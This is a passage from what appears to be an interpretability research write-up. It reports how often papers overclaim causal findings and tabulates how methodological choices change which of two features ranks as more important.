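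They also studied how often researchers claim more than their methods support. They sorted the methods and wording of 186 claims from 50 papers into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and claims about mechanisms or about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, overwriting some heads can show that they affect an answer, but calling them "the circuit" suggests that nothing else could produce the answer. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording was stronger than the method supported. The figure fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may be conventional. Language models did the sorting, and when the main one repeated it with a fixed prompt, the figure was only 41.9%. The exact share is uncertain, but such wording is common.

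"This is the most important feature" is just such a claim. To give it a definite meaning, a ranking by specificity must state:

- the prompts, and whether it averages scores over them or pools them
- the intervention distribution, and how far it takes activations from their usual values
- the grain of the cause and of the effect, including which groups of components compete and which tokens count as different outcomes
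- what we hold fixed while setting each component, and at what values
- error bars that allow for the number of components compared

The table shows how much these choices matter for the gate and the content feature. In the first row, the gate is on 90% of the time, and each later row changes one thing.

| Choice | Content feature | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Prompts that turn the gate on only 25% of the time | 0.34 bits | 0.81 bits |
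| Content feature set to one of its values 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time | 0.11 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Content values merged into two pairs | 0.58 bits | 0.47 bits |
| The four content tokens counted as one outcome | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Gate held off while we set the content feature | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

Four of the five changes put the gate first. Merging the content values into pairs leaves the content feature ahead by only 0.11 bits, so if each score were uncertain by 0.1 bits, we couldn't say which feature ranked higher.
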